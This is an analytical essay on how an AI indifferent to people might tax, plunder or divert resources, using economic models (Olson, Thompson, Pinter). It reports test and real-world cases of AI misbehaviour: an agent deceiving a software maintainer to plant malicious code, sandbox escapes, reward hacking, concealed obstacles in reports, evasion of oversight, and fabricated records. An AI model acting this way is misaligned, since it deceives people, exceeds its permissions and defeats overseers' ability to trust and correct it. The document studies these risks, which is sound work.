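Forethought focuses mostly on AI that serves a human plotter, but it also describes a plotter who relies on AI that only pretends to be loyal. The coup might succeed for a time, until the AI took power for itself. The running example has no human plotter. People are in some ways worse off under an AI than under a dictator, but they may be better off in one important way.

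A dictator and any family they have need food, clean air and competent doctors, and it is hard to keep good hospitals for them in a country that trains no nurses. The freight AI needs power stations and chip factories, which are useful to people only incidentally. A dictator's personal wants also have some limit, since another palace adds little for someone who already has dozens. The freight AI can always try to improve its results by another decimal place, even if each one is harder to reach.

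Dictators also grow old, and their generals and officials start to think about who will come next. A would-be successor may promise reforms in return for support. Even without such a bargain, a ruler's death can open the way to change. The freight AI doesn't age. Engineers may replace it with a newer version, but if the old version helps train the new one, the goal could carry over. Powerful AI could reduce this difference between dictators and the freight AI. Forethought warns that coup leaders could use such AI to pursue their goals far into the future.

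The possible advantage is that no human group gains from the arrangement as a whole. Regimes often survive through supporters who would lose everything if the regime fell. A dictator's relatives, officers and favoured businesses live off the regime and will fight to keep it. In the example country, by contrast, the ministers who appointed the freight AI are losing along with the hauliers, so almost everyone would gain by getting rid of it.

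An AI that cares about no one can still pay people. The landowners near the ports have sold at record prices, and engineers at the data centres earn more than surgeons. They have good reason to defend the system while the money lasts, and the system has a reason to keep paying them as long as they are useful. The lack of a human master could also make the problem harder to recognise. An investigator who asks who is getting rich will find landowners who profited but no conspiracy, and an audit for secret loyalties will find none.

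### Indifference by accident

An AI like this could arise without any developer wanting it. Suppose training compares two versions of the freight AI that differ only in λ. On most days both versions plan the same routes and get the same score, so training favours neither. Occasionally, the version with a positive λ sends a lorry to a clinic off its predicted route. The forecast for that lorry is then wrong, so this version scores slightly lower and training weakens whatever tendency led to the detour. After enough such days, the AI has very little regard for people left. The researcher Paul Christiano has raised a broader concern of this kind about goals that are easy to measure.

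Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, lists this general problem among the risks it considers in training, under the name "Goodharting". One common result is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task, as the boat-racing AI did. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a comparison by the security company Gray Swan of how often leading models do this. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, over 25 test scenarios, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

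These figures show that chasing the score is very common in some widely used systems. But the gap between companies suggests that training does not make it inevitable, and that developers who work on the problem can reduce it a great deal.

On the opposing view, developers now do more than reward a single number, which is all the developers in the running example did. Fortune reports that OpenAI, like other leading AI companies, is looking for ways to give its models an inherent sense of right and wrong. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes changes to training, from the mix of text used early on to the way it grades the model during reinforcement learning. OpenAI says the model is better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Defenders of this view can add that such models first learn from a vast amount of human writing,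 much of it about what people owe one another. If so, λ starts above zero and later training can raise it.

This is a reasonable case against assuming that indifference is the default. But an AI that follows rules and cares about nobody would probably also stay within its authorised scope, so such tests can't establish that λ is positive. A ministry might also buy a well-trained model and then train it further on freight forecasts alone, in which case the argument about the clinic would apply again.

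### What recent tests have found

The most detailed evidence of misbehaviour comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. It gave seven models tasks on these networks, such as finding a protected piece of data, over 122 runs in total. The testers left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to see the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs.

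Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people and used them to press one of the project's real maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged its proposal, it edited what it had done earlier to make it look harmless. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

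The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It noted that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer's refusal is a small example of the check that Forethought describes, because the plan needed a person's approval.

AISI gives several reasons for caution about what the behaviour means. The tasks were hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, though, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI also can't yet be sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed the situation was fictional. The 10 runs are not independent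 evidence, because one agent left accounts and materials that later agents found and used.

Misbehaviour in a test does not prove that a model has a stable goal that is indifferent to humans. The Mythos 5 agent may have given the maintainer no weight, given people some weight but less than finishing the task, or taken the maintainer for part of an exercise. Its conduct over three days in July is compatible with all three explanations. Researchers would need to see the same preference in unrelated settings to show a stable goal, including settings where acting on it meant giving up something the model had been trained to pursue.

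Newer models have done better on some related tests. For its September models, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing its greater uncertainty after recent incidents in hacking tests. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. Before that it had run more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox:

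| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Anthropic again judged the risk to be low, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed. The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is large, and it occurred in a setting that gave the model a strong reason to misbehave. But suspicion of being in a test also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The scenarios also tested only whether the model respected a boundary, and crossing it would not necessarily have made anyone worse off.

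OpenAI's newest results are more mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to OpenAI's findings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The news site Transformer had already raised the concern that GPT-6 Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass tests.

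OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes evidence against the suspicion that models behave well only when someone is watching. In a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to check, the models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores seem to be somewhat informative about real behaviour.

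AI systems have also failed in real use. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* was published in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Cases* mentions invented data, attempts to evade oversight and files uploaded without the user's consent. Not every failure is a sign of indifference. In one case that OpenAI describes, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them. A careful but literal-minded assistant could have made the same mistake.

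A system that serves people well only while it benefits from doing so would be the hardest to detect, because it would pass any test in which good behaviour was in its interest. To expose it, a test would have to let the model gain by draining people's resources, and the model would have to believe it would not be caught. That belief is hard to create in models that recognise tests. OpenAI's auditing comes closest to such a test. Other AI agents use a large amount of computing to look for situations in which a model misbehaves, adjusting the task after each attempt. They have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a job, and models that made up replacement records without telling the user. In both cases the models put completing the task ahead of someone else's interests, but these findings don't show what the same models would do if they controlled a treasury.

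## Whether a ruling AI would tax people or plunder them

Economists have long studied how self-interested rulers use a treasury. Such a ruler may still leave people much of their wealth, because next year's revenue depends on it. If the same is true of an AI with a λ of zero, people could do better under it than its goal alone would suggest.

### Why some bandits settle down

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) started from the puzzle of why anyone would prefer a thief who stays to thieves who soon leave. In the 1920s, warlords ruled much of China, taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, also hunted down bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

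A roving bandit takes everything he can, because the next gang will get whatever he leaves. People who expect to lose what they make produce very little, and before long there is hardly anything to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can instead take part of what people produce every year. Since they keep the rest, they have a reason to plant, save and build, which gives him more to tax. He will also pay for policing or irrigation if it raises his revenue by more than it costs. Olson compares him to a rancher who guards and waters his cattle, and not to a wolf hunting elk. (Ranchers also slaughter their cattle, so this is only mildly comforting.)

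The settled bandit has an encompassing interest, a stake in his subjects' output that gives him a reason to take less than everything. That reason gets stronger as his share grows. A ruler who collects a third of national income bears a third of any fall in it, so he stops raising taxes when the last pound he collects costs the country three. Likewise, he will pay for a road only if it adds at least three pounds to national income for every pound it costs, although the country would gain from any road that added more than one.

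The freight AI's stake in the economy is tiny at first. Half a per cent of freight charges is much less than half a per cent of national income, so by this rule the AI could profitably keep taking until each extra pound cost the country more than £200. Olson makes the same point about American lobbies. A typical one represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity, so it has no reason to stop until the damage is at least a hundred times its gain. The freight AI would become more careful with the economy as its share grew, so the early years of the drain could be the most wasteful for each pound taken.

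All of this assumes the ruler wants revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) gives Stalin and Mao as examples of settled rulers who did not behave like profit-maximisers. Olson could answer that Stalin's system took a larger share of output for its own purposes than any other regime had. But a ruler who wants something other than money may accept a poorer country to get it. The freight AI's goal is accurate forecasts, and money is only a means to that goal. Street markets and one-off deliveries are hard to predict, so the AI might shut them down even though they bring in freight charges.

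### When people can punish the AI or leave

Thompson applies this reasoning to an indifferent AI that needs people's zinc. The June 2026 revision covers four cases, each putting people in a weaker position than the last.

The analysis begins with a government that can still punish the AI. The AI wants zinc that belongs to people, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can do nothing, or they can pay to recover the zinc and punish the AI, for instance by capping its electricity. The AI does best if it steals and nobody responds, less well if it buys, and worst if it steals and is punished. It therefore buys if it expects people to respond and steals if it doesn't. People will respond if doing so would cost them less than losing the zinc.

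Thompson accepts that people might sensibly put up with some theft, as they put up with some crime. An AI that stole slowly could exploit this. Suppose a full audit of the freight AI would cost the state £50 million. If the AI overcharges hauliers by £40 million a year, the audit is not worth its cost in any single year. After ten years, though, the hauliers have lost £400 million, eight times the price of an audit. A parliament that considered the whole decade would order one, but a finance minister defending this year's budget might not.

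Suppose that no government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring territories, and people can move part of their production there. An AI that strips its own territory loses producers to its rivals. A patient AI therefore skims, taking little enough that people stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". Competition between the AIs reduces how much they take, but it doesn't get anyone a fair price. The AI still never pays for the zinc, because skimming is always more profitable for it than buying.

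This protects people only if they can leave with something valuable. A haulier can register lorries in the next country, but a farmer can't move fields there. It also requires that a rival takes less than the local AI and that the rivals don't collude. The freight AI could weaken the protection without threatening anyone, by making it slow and expensive to move lorries across the border.

### The monopolist's choice

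If people have nowhere to go, the AI can trade, tax or plunder. Trading always pays it less than taxing. Its choice between taxing and plundering depends on four quantities:

- S is what it gets in the first year if it plunders.
- T is what it gets every year if it taxes.
- s is what it gets in each later year from a country it has plundered, where people have little reason to produce.
- δ (the Greek letter delta) is its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain now.

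S is larger than T, and T is larger than s. With a δ of 0.9, £100 next year is worth £90 today, and £100 the year after is worth £81. Adding up all the years, taxing for ever is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)

and plundering is worth

S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs/(1 − δ)

The AI taxes if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs, which rearranges to Thompson's condition:

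δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is the extra amount the AI would get this year by plundering. The left-hand side is the fall in its takings afterwards, discounted by one year.

Thompson gives no figures, so these are only illustrative. If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the AI taxes when δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. Raising s to 25 raises that threshold to 70/75, or about 0.93. The table shows what each plan is worth to the AI at three levels of patience.

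| δ | Taxing for ever | Plundering, s = 10 | Plundering, s = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100 | 123 | 158 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 190 | 325 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 290 | 575 |

At a δ of 0.9, the AI taxes a country that would yield only 10 a year after plunder but plunders one that would still yield 25. Plunder is therefore more attractive when people would keep working hard after losing everything.

Thompson concludes that a patient AI would behave as a "rational autocrat". It might limit itself, with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people who trusted the limit would invest more. Olson is more doubtful, because no judge can overrule an absolute ruler, so subjects can never be sure that the ruler will keep such promises. People might trust a limit written into software more than a king's word, but only if someone other than the AI controlled the software.

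The same reasoning extends to slavery. Thompson argues that an AI that owned people would feed them, treat their illnesses and educate them as far as this raised the long-term value of their output. It would also avoid torture that made them less productive, he argues. This is a very low standard of treatment, and it leaves out anyone whose output does not cover the cost of feeding them.

### Why a long life does not guarantee patience

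Thompson expects a powerful AI to be patient because a digital system with backups has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. But a ruler's restraint depends on how long he expects to rule, which can be much shorter than his life. Copies of the freight AI might survive on backup disks for a thousand years after a newer system had taken over the treasury. Olson points out that a ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that time. He also has no reason to repay his debts or keep the currency sound, and at the extreme he becomes a roving bandit again.

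Suppose the freight AI has a δ of 0.95 but estimates a 20 per cent chance each year that parliament will replace it. A gain next year is then worth only 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 of a gain now, just below the 0.78 that taxation requires when s is 10. A parliament that kept threatening to replace the AI, without being able to do it quickly, could provoke the plunder it feared. Developers could also provoke plunder by training an AI to care only about the near future, perhaps to stop it from making long-term plans.

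If the AI had a successor with the same goal, it would plan further ahead, as a king does when he has an heir. Olson thinks this gave subjects good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king."

An AI that was sure of its position might still be in a hurry if it had a profitable use for the money. Suppose the freight AI can invest its takings in chips and power stations at a yearly return of r. Each pound it takes today becomes 1 + r pounds next year, so a pound that arrives next year is worth 1/(1 + r) today, and this is its δ. A δ of 0.78 corresponds to a return of about 29 per cent, so with s at 10 an AI that could earn more than that would plunder. With s at 25, a return of just over 7 per cent would be enough. (Thompson does not make this calculation, and both thresholds depend on the invented figures.)

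Few investors today earn 29 per cent year after year, but an AI that used what it took to build better chips might do so for a while. The return would probably fall as it ran out of good projects. That might make the AI more willing to wait for tax revenue, but by then it might already have plundered the country. Growth in the human economy would make plunder less attractive. If everything the AI could take from people in later years also grew by 10 per cent a year, whether it had plundered them or not, it would need a return of about 41 per cent before plundering them was more profitable than taxing them.

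### Refusing to produce

In Thompson's last case, the AI has no stake in the future because it gets only one chance to take anything. People move first. The AI would steal the zinc if they produced a lot of it, so they produce only enough for themselves and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. The AI cannot steal zinc that does not exist yet, and the little that exists is not worth the effort of taking, so it must either pay or go elsewhere.

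If buying the zinc is worth E to the AI, its best alternative is worth I, and β (beta) is its discount factor over the wait for delivery, it pays when

βE ≥ I

If E is 60 and I is 45, for example, β must be at least 0.75. The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. In theory, people are better off here than under a monopolist that taxes them, because the AI pays for what it gets.

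However, this threat works only for things people have yet to make. Much of what the freight AI wants already exists, including power stations, flat land and savings in banks. A strong enough buyer can also defeat the threat by forcing people to work. Many colonial governments in Africa did this to subsistence farmers by charging a hut tax in cash, which the farmers could pay only by working for wages or growing crops for sale. In the Congo, agents of King Leopold II of Belgium took hostages to make villagers gather rubber.

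### When people are no longer worth taxing

Taxation and credit protect people only while the AI wants what people produce. Thompson uses comparative advantage to defend the assumption that it would. Even an AI that was better than people at everything, including mining, would have limited computing power. It might have better uses for that power, such as engineering problems that only it could solve, and would then gain more by leaving the mining to people.

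People could do something useful for the AI, but their work might not be worth more than the resources they use. Suppose a miner produces zinc worth £20,000 a year to the AI and uses land, electricity and food that the AI could turn into £30,000 worth of computing. The AI would gain by taking those resources and doing without the zinc.

If machines can replace people, a plundered country goes on producing, which raises s and makes plunder more attractive to the monopolist. Once s reaches T, taxation isn't worthwhile at any δ below 1. With S at 100, T at 30 and s at 35, the condition requires a δ of about 1.08, so the AI would have to care more about next year's gains than about this year's. It could therefore switch from taxing to plundering as its robots improved, even if its goal and patience stayed the same.

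The AI might also want something that people occupy rather than something they make. If the freight AI needs a valley for a reservoir to cool its data centres, the farms there are in its way. They are safe only if the tax on their crops is worth more to the AI than the reservoir.

An AI that wanted nothing from people could still harm them, for example by polluting a river. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that worse harm would give them more reason to find a way to pay. But payment would work only if people had something the AI wanted, and this AI would want nothing they own.

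### Tribute as a kind of drain

Even where the encompassing interest restrains a monopolist, people pay tribute every year and get nothing in return, which is extraction. With the figures used above, taxing takes 1,500 from them over 50 years, whereas plunder followed by 10 a year takes 590. They are still better off with the tax, because they keep enough to live on and to invest. Thompson offers this restraint as grounds for optimism, but it also supports the fourth premise of the argument about erosion, that the AI gains most from a gradual drain.

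This argument counts against the sixth premise, that the losses become irreversible. An AI with a large stake in taxable output would not let that output collapse, and it would repair the roads and train the engineers it relied on. A society can pay tribute for centuries without being exhausted. Olson notes that most people lived under rulers of this kind from the first settled farming until about the French Revolution, and that civilisation advanced a long way in that time.

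The AI would have no reason to maintain anything that did not raise its revenue or protect its position. It would keep a court that enforced freight contracts, but not one that heard complaints against the AI. It might pay for engineering schools and close the history departments. Pensioners' medical care would probably cost it more than they pay in tax on what they buy. The country could report steady output for decades while its people lost the means to limit their rulers.

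### Whether AIs would rather trade

Some critics of takeover scenarios, including the researcher Matthew Barnett, argue that even misaligned AIs would mostly trade and keep the law because they would have little reason to take anything by force. Seizing power is risky and expensive, and an AI that is far better than people at earning money can get rich by selling its work. It would gain little by crushing people who were too weak to threaten it. AIs would also benefit from secure property rights, since newer systems would eventually overtake each of them. An AI that helped strip people of their wealth would set a precedent that a stronger AI could use against it.

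This is a serious argument if there are many AIs and none could overpower the rest. Its defenders accept that it might not hold for a single AI with nearly all the power, and the freight AI has no equal inside its own country. Opponents add that AIs could obey the law until they could safely break it, or agree among themselves to divide up what people own.

People's fears could also upset a peaceful arrangement. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people either trust an AI or shut it down first, while the AI either cooperates or fights. Trust and cooperation give both sides a high payoff. But if the AI would do at least as well by attacking people who trusted it, people are better off shutting it down, and the peace is unstable. Even an AI that would do better by cooperating might fight if it expected people to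 shut it down, and they might shut it down because they expected it to fight. A stable peace would therefore require both that the AI had good reasons to keep the law and that people believed those reasons would last.

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested how AI agents deal with one another when nobody tells them to trade. They ran 24 small simulated worlds for 25 days each. Each world had six identical agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. An agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus a little every time it called its model, and dropped out when it had none left. The only source of new energy was three cybersecurity tasks a day, which yielded 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could also send messages, hold elections and give each other energy.

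In a separate trial without any paid tasks, the agents talked and chose leaders but never transferred any energy. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, which had paid tasks, they made 86 transfers, 34 of them to agents that could not otherwise have met the next day's charge. The elected agent assigned the work in six of these worlds, and a random process assigned it in the other six. Elected agents who assigned the work took more of it for themselves, and inequality was higher. But there were fewer days when nobody was given work, and the longest spells of exclusion were shorter. These elected agents were a little like a settled bandit, who provides order and takes payment in return.

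In four more worlds, Zhang and Shang removed the consequences of running out of energy. Agents there made only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds, but still competed for control of the tasks. The generosity in the other worlds may therefore have depended on agents needing one another to survive.

The experiments provide little evidence about trade between strong AIs and weak people, because the agents started as equals and no humans took part. More importantly, the agents could not take energy from each other by force, so the results cannot show whether they would have preferred theft to trade.

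### Whether a power-seeking AI would restrain itself

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, also expects AIs to trade, but for a different reason. Gans starts with a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI that is stronger than every person, and always has a use for more resources, ends up owning everything. But gaining power takes resources, and the AI starts with none, so it must first take from the weakest people, which must require no resources. It then uses what it took to gain power over slightly stronger people. If each step yields more resources than it uses, the AI continues until it is stronger than everyone. In the example country, it might start with small hauliers, move on to port operators and finish with the banks.

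Gans then asks how an AI would gain this power. His answer assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other, specialised AIs. To become more powerful, an AI that makes paperclips would have to create one whose goal was power. That AI would become stronger than its maker and take its maker's resources along with everyone else's. The paperclip AI would foresee ending up with no paperclips, so it would never create this rival. It could safely create AIs for research, because it could withhold resources from them. Without the power to take anything, the paperclip AI would have to get what it needed through voluntary trade.

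The argument is that an AI would have the same difficulty controlling a stronger AI as people would. It fails if the AI can gain power without creating anything whose goals differ from its own. Gans accepts that the danger returns if a single AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal, and leaves open whether this is possible. Copies that shared a goal would also avoid the problem, and Thompson assumes an AI strong enough to control any helpers it creates. The freight AI hardly needs such helpers, because ministers have already given it power over the treasury. In VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans suggests that the greater risk is that someone succeeds in building an AI with the goal of acquiring power.

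### What stronger societies have done

Colonial history has many cases of a strong group meeting a weaker one that it had little reason to care about. British settlers in Australia mainly wanted land for sheep and crops, and they took it. Most had little use for what its inhabitants produced. The settlers' well-developed property law protected them from each other but treated the continent as if it had belonged to nobody, a doctrine that Australia's highest court did not reject until 1992. AIs with good reasons to respect each other's property could exclude people from that protection in the same way.

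The East India Company in Bengal seems closer to a settled bandit. In 1765 the trading firm won the right to collect the province's land revenue, which gave it a large stake in the harvest. Famine struck in 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that at least a third of the inhabitants had died (historians dispute the figure) and that the Company had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768. An owner planning fifty years ahead would probably have cut taxes, but the Company's shareholders wanted dividends, and many of its officials hoped to go home rich within a few years. The freight AI has no such officials, so it might look after its tax base better than the Company did.

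People under the freight AI would have a disadvantage that colonial subjects did not, because some people in the colonial powers cared about what was happening. An international campaign against the abuses in the Congo helped force Leopold to hand the territory over to the Belgian state in 1908, partly because it made enough European voters and politicians feel ashamed. The freight AI would respond to such a campaign only if it threatened the AI's revenue, forecasts or hold on the treasury.

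## When an AI spends entrusted resources on its own ends

A ruler who taxes or plunders takes what belongs to other people. The freight AI can also divert resources the state has already given it to manage. When it moves a night's computing from timetables to its forecasting model, nobody pays a higher charge, and the accounts still record the data centre as working on freight.

Economists treat this kind of diversion as a principal-agent problem. The principal, here the ministry, gives an agent resources and a task, but the agent wants something different and the principal can't watch everything it does. Employers deal with this by writing contracts that reward results and punish misuse. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare these contracts to the reward that developers specify for an AI. Neither covers every circumstance, so developers can build an AI that is very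 good at optimising without being sure what it optimises.

The owner keeps formal authority over how an AI uses its capacity, but the AI makes the actual decisions, and the owner can't undo them once the AI has carried them out. A minister who discovers the model runs can forbid any more of them but can't recover the electricity they used last night.

If the freight AI spends a week on a new timetable that turns out to be useless, it has wasted the week but not diverted it, because it was trying in good faith to do its job.

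### How an AI divides its capacity

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, models this choice in an economy of many small firms. Take a software company. Its AI can write the software that the owner wants to sell, or it can spend the same computing on passing performance tests without delivering software that works. The owner cares only about profit. The AI cares about profit and also about its test score, which Pinter calls a proxy score. It chooses how much to divert so as to make this sum as large as possible:

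m(X)Π(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

- A is the firm's total computing capacity and b is the part that the AI diverts, which leaves A − b for useful work.
- Π (capital pi) is the firm's profit from that useful work.
- X is total diversion across all firms.
- m(X) is the share of profit that people can expect to keep. More diversion raises the chance, q, of a common loss that hits every firm. If people would keep a fraction ρ (rho) of their income after such a loss, m = 1 − q + ρq.
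- ψ (psi) is the weight that the AI puts on its proxy score.
- b₀ sets how quickly the gain from further diversion falls. When b₀ is small, it falls fast.

Suppose the AI diverts one more unit. The firm loses the profit that this unit would have earned, written Π′, and the AI counts this loss as m(X)Π′. The gain is the slope of the second term, which is ψ/(b₀ + b). The AI goes on diverting as long as the gain exceeds the loss, so it stops where

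m(X)Π′ = ψ/(b₀ + b)

Suppose every unit of useful work adds exactly 1 to profit, ψ is 10 and b₀ is 5. If there is no risk of a common loss, m is 1 and the AI diverts 5 units, because 10/(5 + 5) = 1. If people can expect to keep only 80 per cent of profits, m is 0.8 and the AI diverts 7.5 units, because 10/(5 + 7.5) = 0.8.

Now let ψ be 4. When m is 1, the AI diverts nothing, because even the first unit would add to its score at a rate of only 4/5, so it has no reason to act on its misaligned goal. If m fell to 0.5, the same AI would divert 3 units.

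### How prices restrain diversion

In Pinter's model, falling wages discourage diversion. When AI agents divert more, firms have less useful computing, which makes engineers less productive. Firms then want fewer engineers, and because the number of engineers is fixed, wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful computing more profitable, so Π′ rises and each AI loses more by diverting another unit.

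This restraint hurts workers and owners by reducing output, wages and dividends. It also works only if profit matters to the AI, for instance because the firm's revenue pays for its computing. It would have little effect on a state system whose budget stayed the same even when deliveries were late.

The risk of a common loss has the opposite effect. One firm's AI can harm other firms through shared systems or by attacking them, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Pinter assumes that a common loss would cut profits but leave the proxy score unchanged. For example, a coding agent that passed its test keeps the credit even if the company's income later collapses. As the risk grows, useful work therefore becomes worth less to the AI, while the score is worth as much as before. If a loss reduced profits and the score by the same proportion, this effect would disappear.

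The two forces can leave the same economy with more than one possible outcome. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, the agents might divert about 3 per cent of capacity or about 87 per cent. If each agent expects the others to divert little, profits look safe and useful work is worthwhile. If each expects the others to divert a lot, profits look doomed and the agents chase their scores, which makes the expectation come true. (There is a third solution at about 35 per cent, but small errors in what agents expect would push the economy away from it.)

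The example is extreme because it assumes a loss that destroys 99 per cent of output. The chance of that loss is about 14 per cent in the good outcome, and it is nearly certain in the bad one. Still, the example shows that a small rise in ψ could eliminate the good outcome. ψ is 0.023 in the example, and above about 0.027 only the bad outcome remains. To rule out the bad outcome again, ψ would have to fall below about 0.017. Pinter does not model how an economy would move between the two outcomes, so these figures don't show how fast a collapse would be.

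Firms also tend to install more AI than is good for people. Each owner ignores how extra AI across the economy raises wages, which weakens the restraint on diversion and adds to the common risk. In another example, firms each install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best. With two industries the result can reverse, because more AI in the factories that make devices can leave software relatively scarce, and the higher price of software then draws the AI in that industry back to useful work.

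Less diversion does not necessarily leave workers better off. When Pinter lowers the share of tasks that still need people from 65 to 55 per cent, holding AI capacity fixed, useful work becomes more rewarding and diversion falls from 11.4 to 6.6 per cent of capacity. Output rises by about 5 per cent, but wages fall by about 11 per cent.

In a version of the model that runs over many periods, the economy recovers from a loss. A loss that destroys a fifth of one period's income leaves households with less to invest, so the economy has less AI in the next period and less of it is diverted. The chance of another loss drops from 4.9 to 3.0 per cent, then climbs again as savings rebuild the stock of AI. Recovery is built into this version, because households always keep saving and a loss never damages the courts or the banks they save through.

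Markets can also fail completely to restrain AI. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they wear out, and buyers can't reliably distinguish them from the rest. The mutants take over in every stable outcome, until all economic activity consists of AI making AI and people consume nothing. Pinter gets a milder result partly by keeping each AI's goal fixed, whereas Ely and Szentes let the machines that copy themselves fastest displace the others.

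### Asking AI models how much AI would divert

Pinter had no data from which to estimate ψ, ρ or the risk of a common loss, so the paper uses answers from four language models (Grok 4.7, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each was asked three times about a hypothetical 10,000 identical British software firms, each using an AI coding agent for 1,000 hours over a year. With the models' central answers, agents divert 1.0 to 6.6 per cent of capacity, and the yearly chance of a common loss is 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. The feedback from common risk adds at most 0.13 of a percentage point, and none of the twelve sets of answers allows a second, high-diversion outcome.

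This is very weak evidence that diversion would be low. Pinter asked the models directly how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk, so the low figure is mostly their guess passed through the equations. The models also disagreed about what counted as diversion. Pinter could not confirm which versions had answered, and some of the later answers refer to earlier messages, so the twelve may not be independent. The models' bad scenarios also look quite different from their central answers. Two of the 36 imply probabilities of a common loss of about 68 and 83 per cent.

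It would be unwise to treat AI systems as neutral judges of how often AI systems misuse resources. Gemini's and Grok's estimates for diversion without common risk were 4 to 6.5 per cent, while Claude's and GPT's were about 1 to 2 per cent. In Gray Swan's comparison of reward hacking, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 were also far worse than the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. With only four models, the match between the estimates and the reward hacking results may be a coincidence.

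### One AI across many firms

So far each firm has had its own AI, too small to affect wages or the common risk. Pinter also considers a common controller, one AI that decides how many firms use their computing. This is the part of the model closest to the freight AI. Suppose there are several equal controllers and each serves a share α (alpha) of all firms. Each now stops diverting where

ψ/(b₀ + b) = mΠ′[1 − ℓα + α(1 − ℓ)e(A − b)/γ]

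Π′ is still the profit from one more unit of useful work at current wages. ℓ is workers' share of output, γ (gamma) is the percentage by which output rises when useful computing rises by 1 per cent, and e is the proportion by which m falls for each extra unit of diversion. If α is close to zero, the bracket is close to 1 and the condition is the same as before.

The term −ℓα makes diversion more attractive. An AI that serves one small firm takes wages as given, so it counts all of any lost profit. A controller of many firms takes into account that wages fall when all of them do less useful work, which offsets part of the lost profit. If one controller serves every firm and workers receive 60 per cent of output, it counts only 40p of each pound of lost profit that a separate AI would count in full.

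The last term in the bracket makes diversion less attractive. An AI that serves one firm among 10,000 has practically no effect on the chance of a common loss, so it ignores that chance. An AI that controlled all 10,000 firms would bring the loss on all its clients. This resembles Olson's encompassing interest, except that the AI has a stake only in its clients' profits and still counts wages as a cost.

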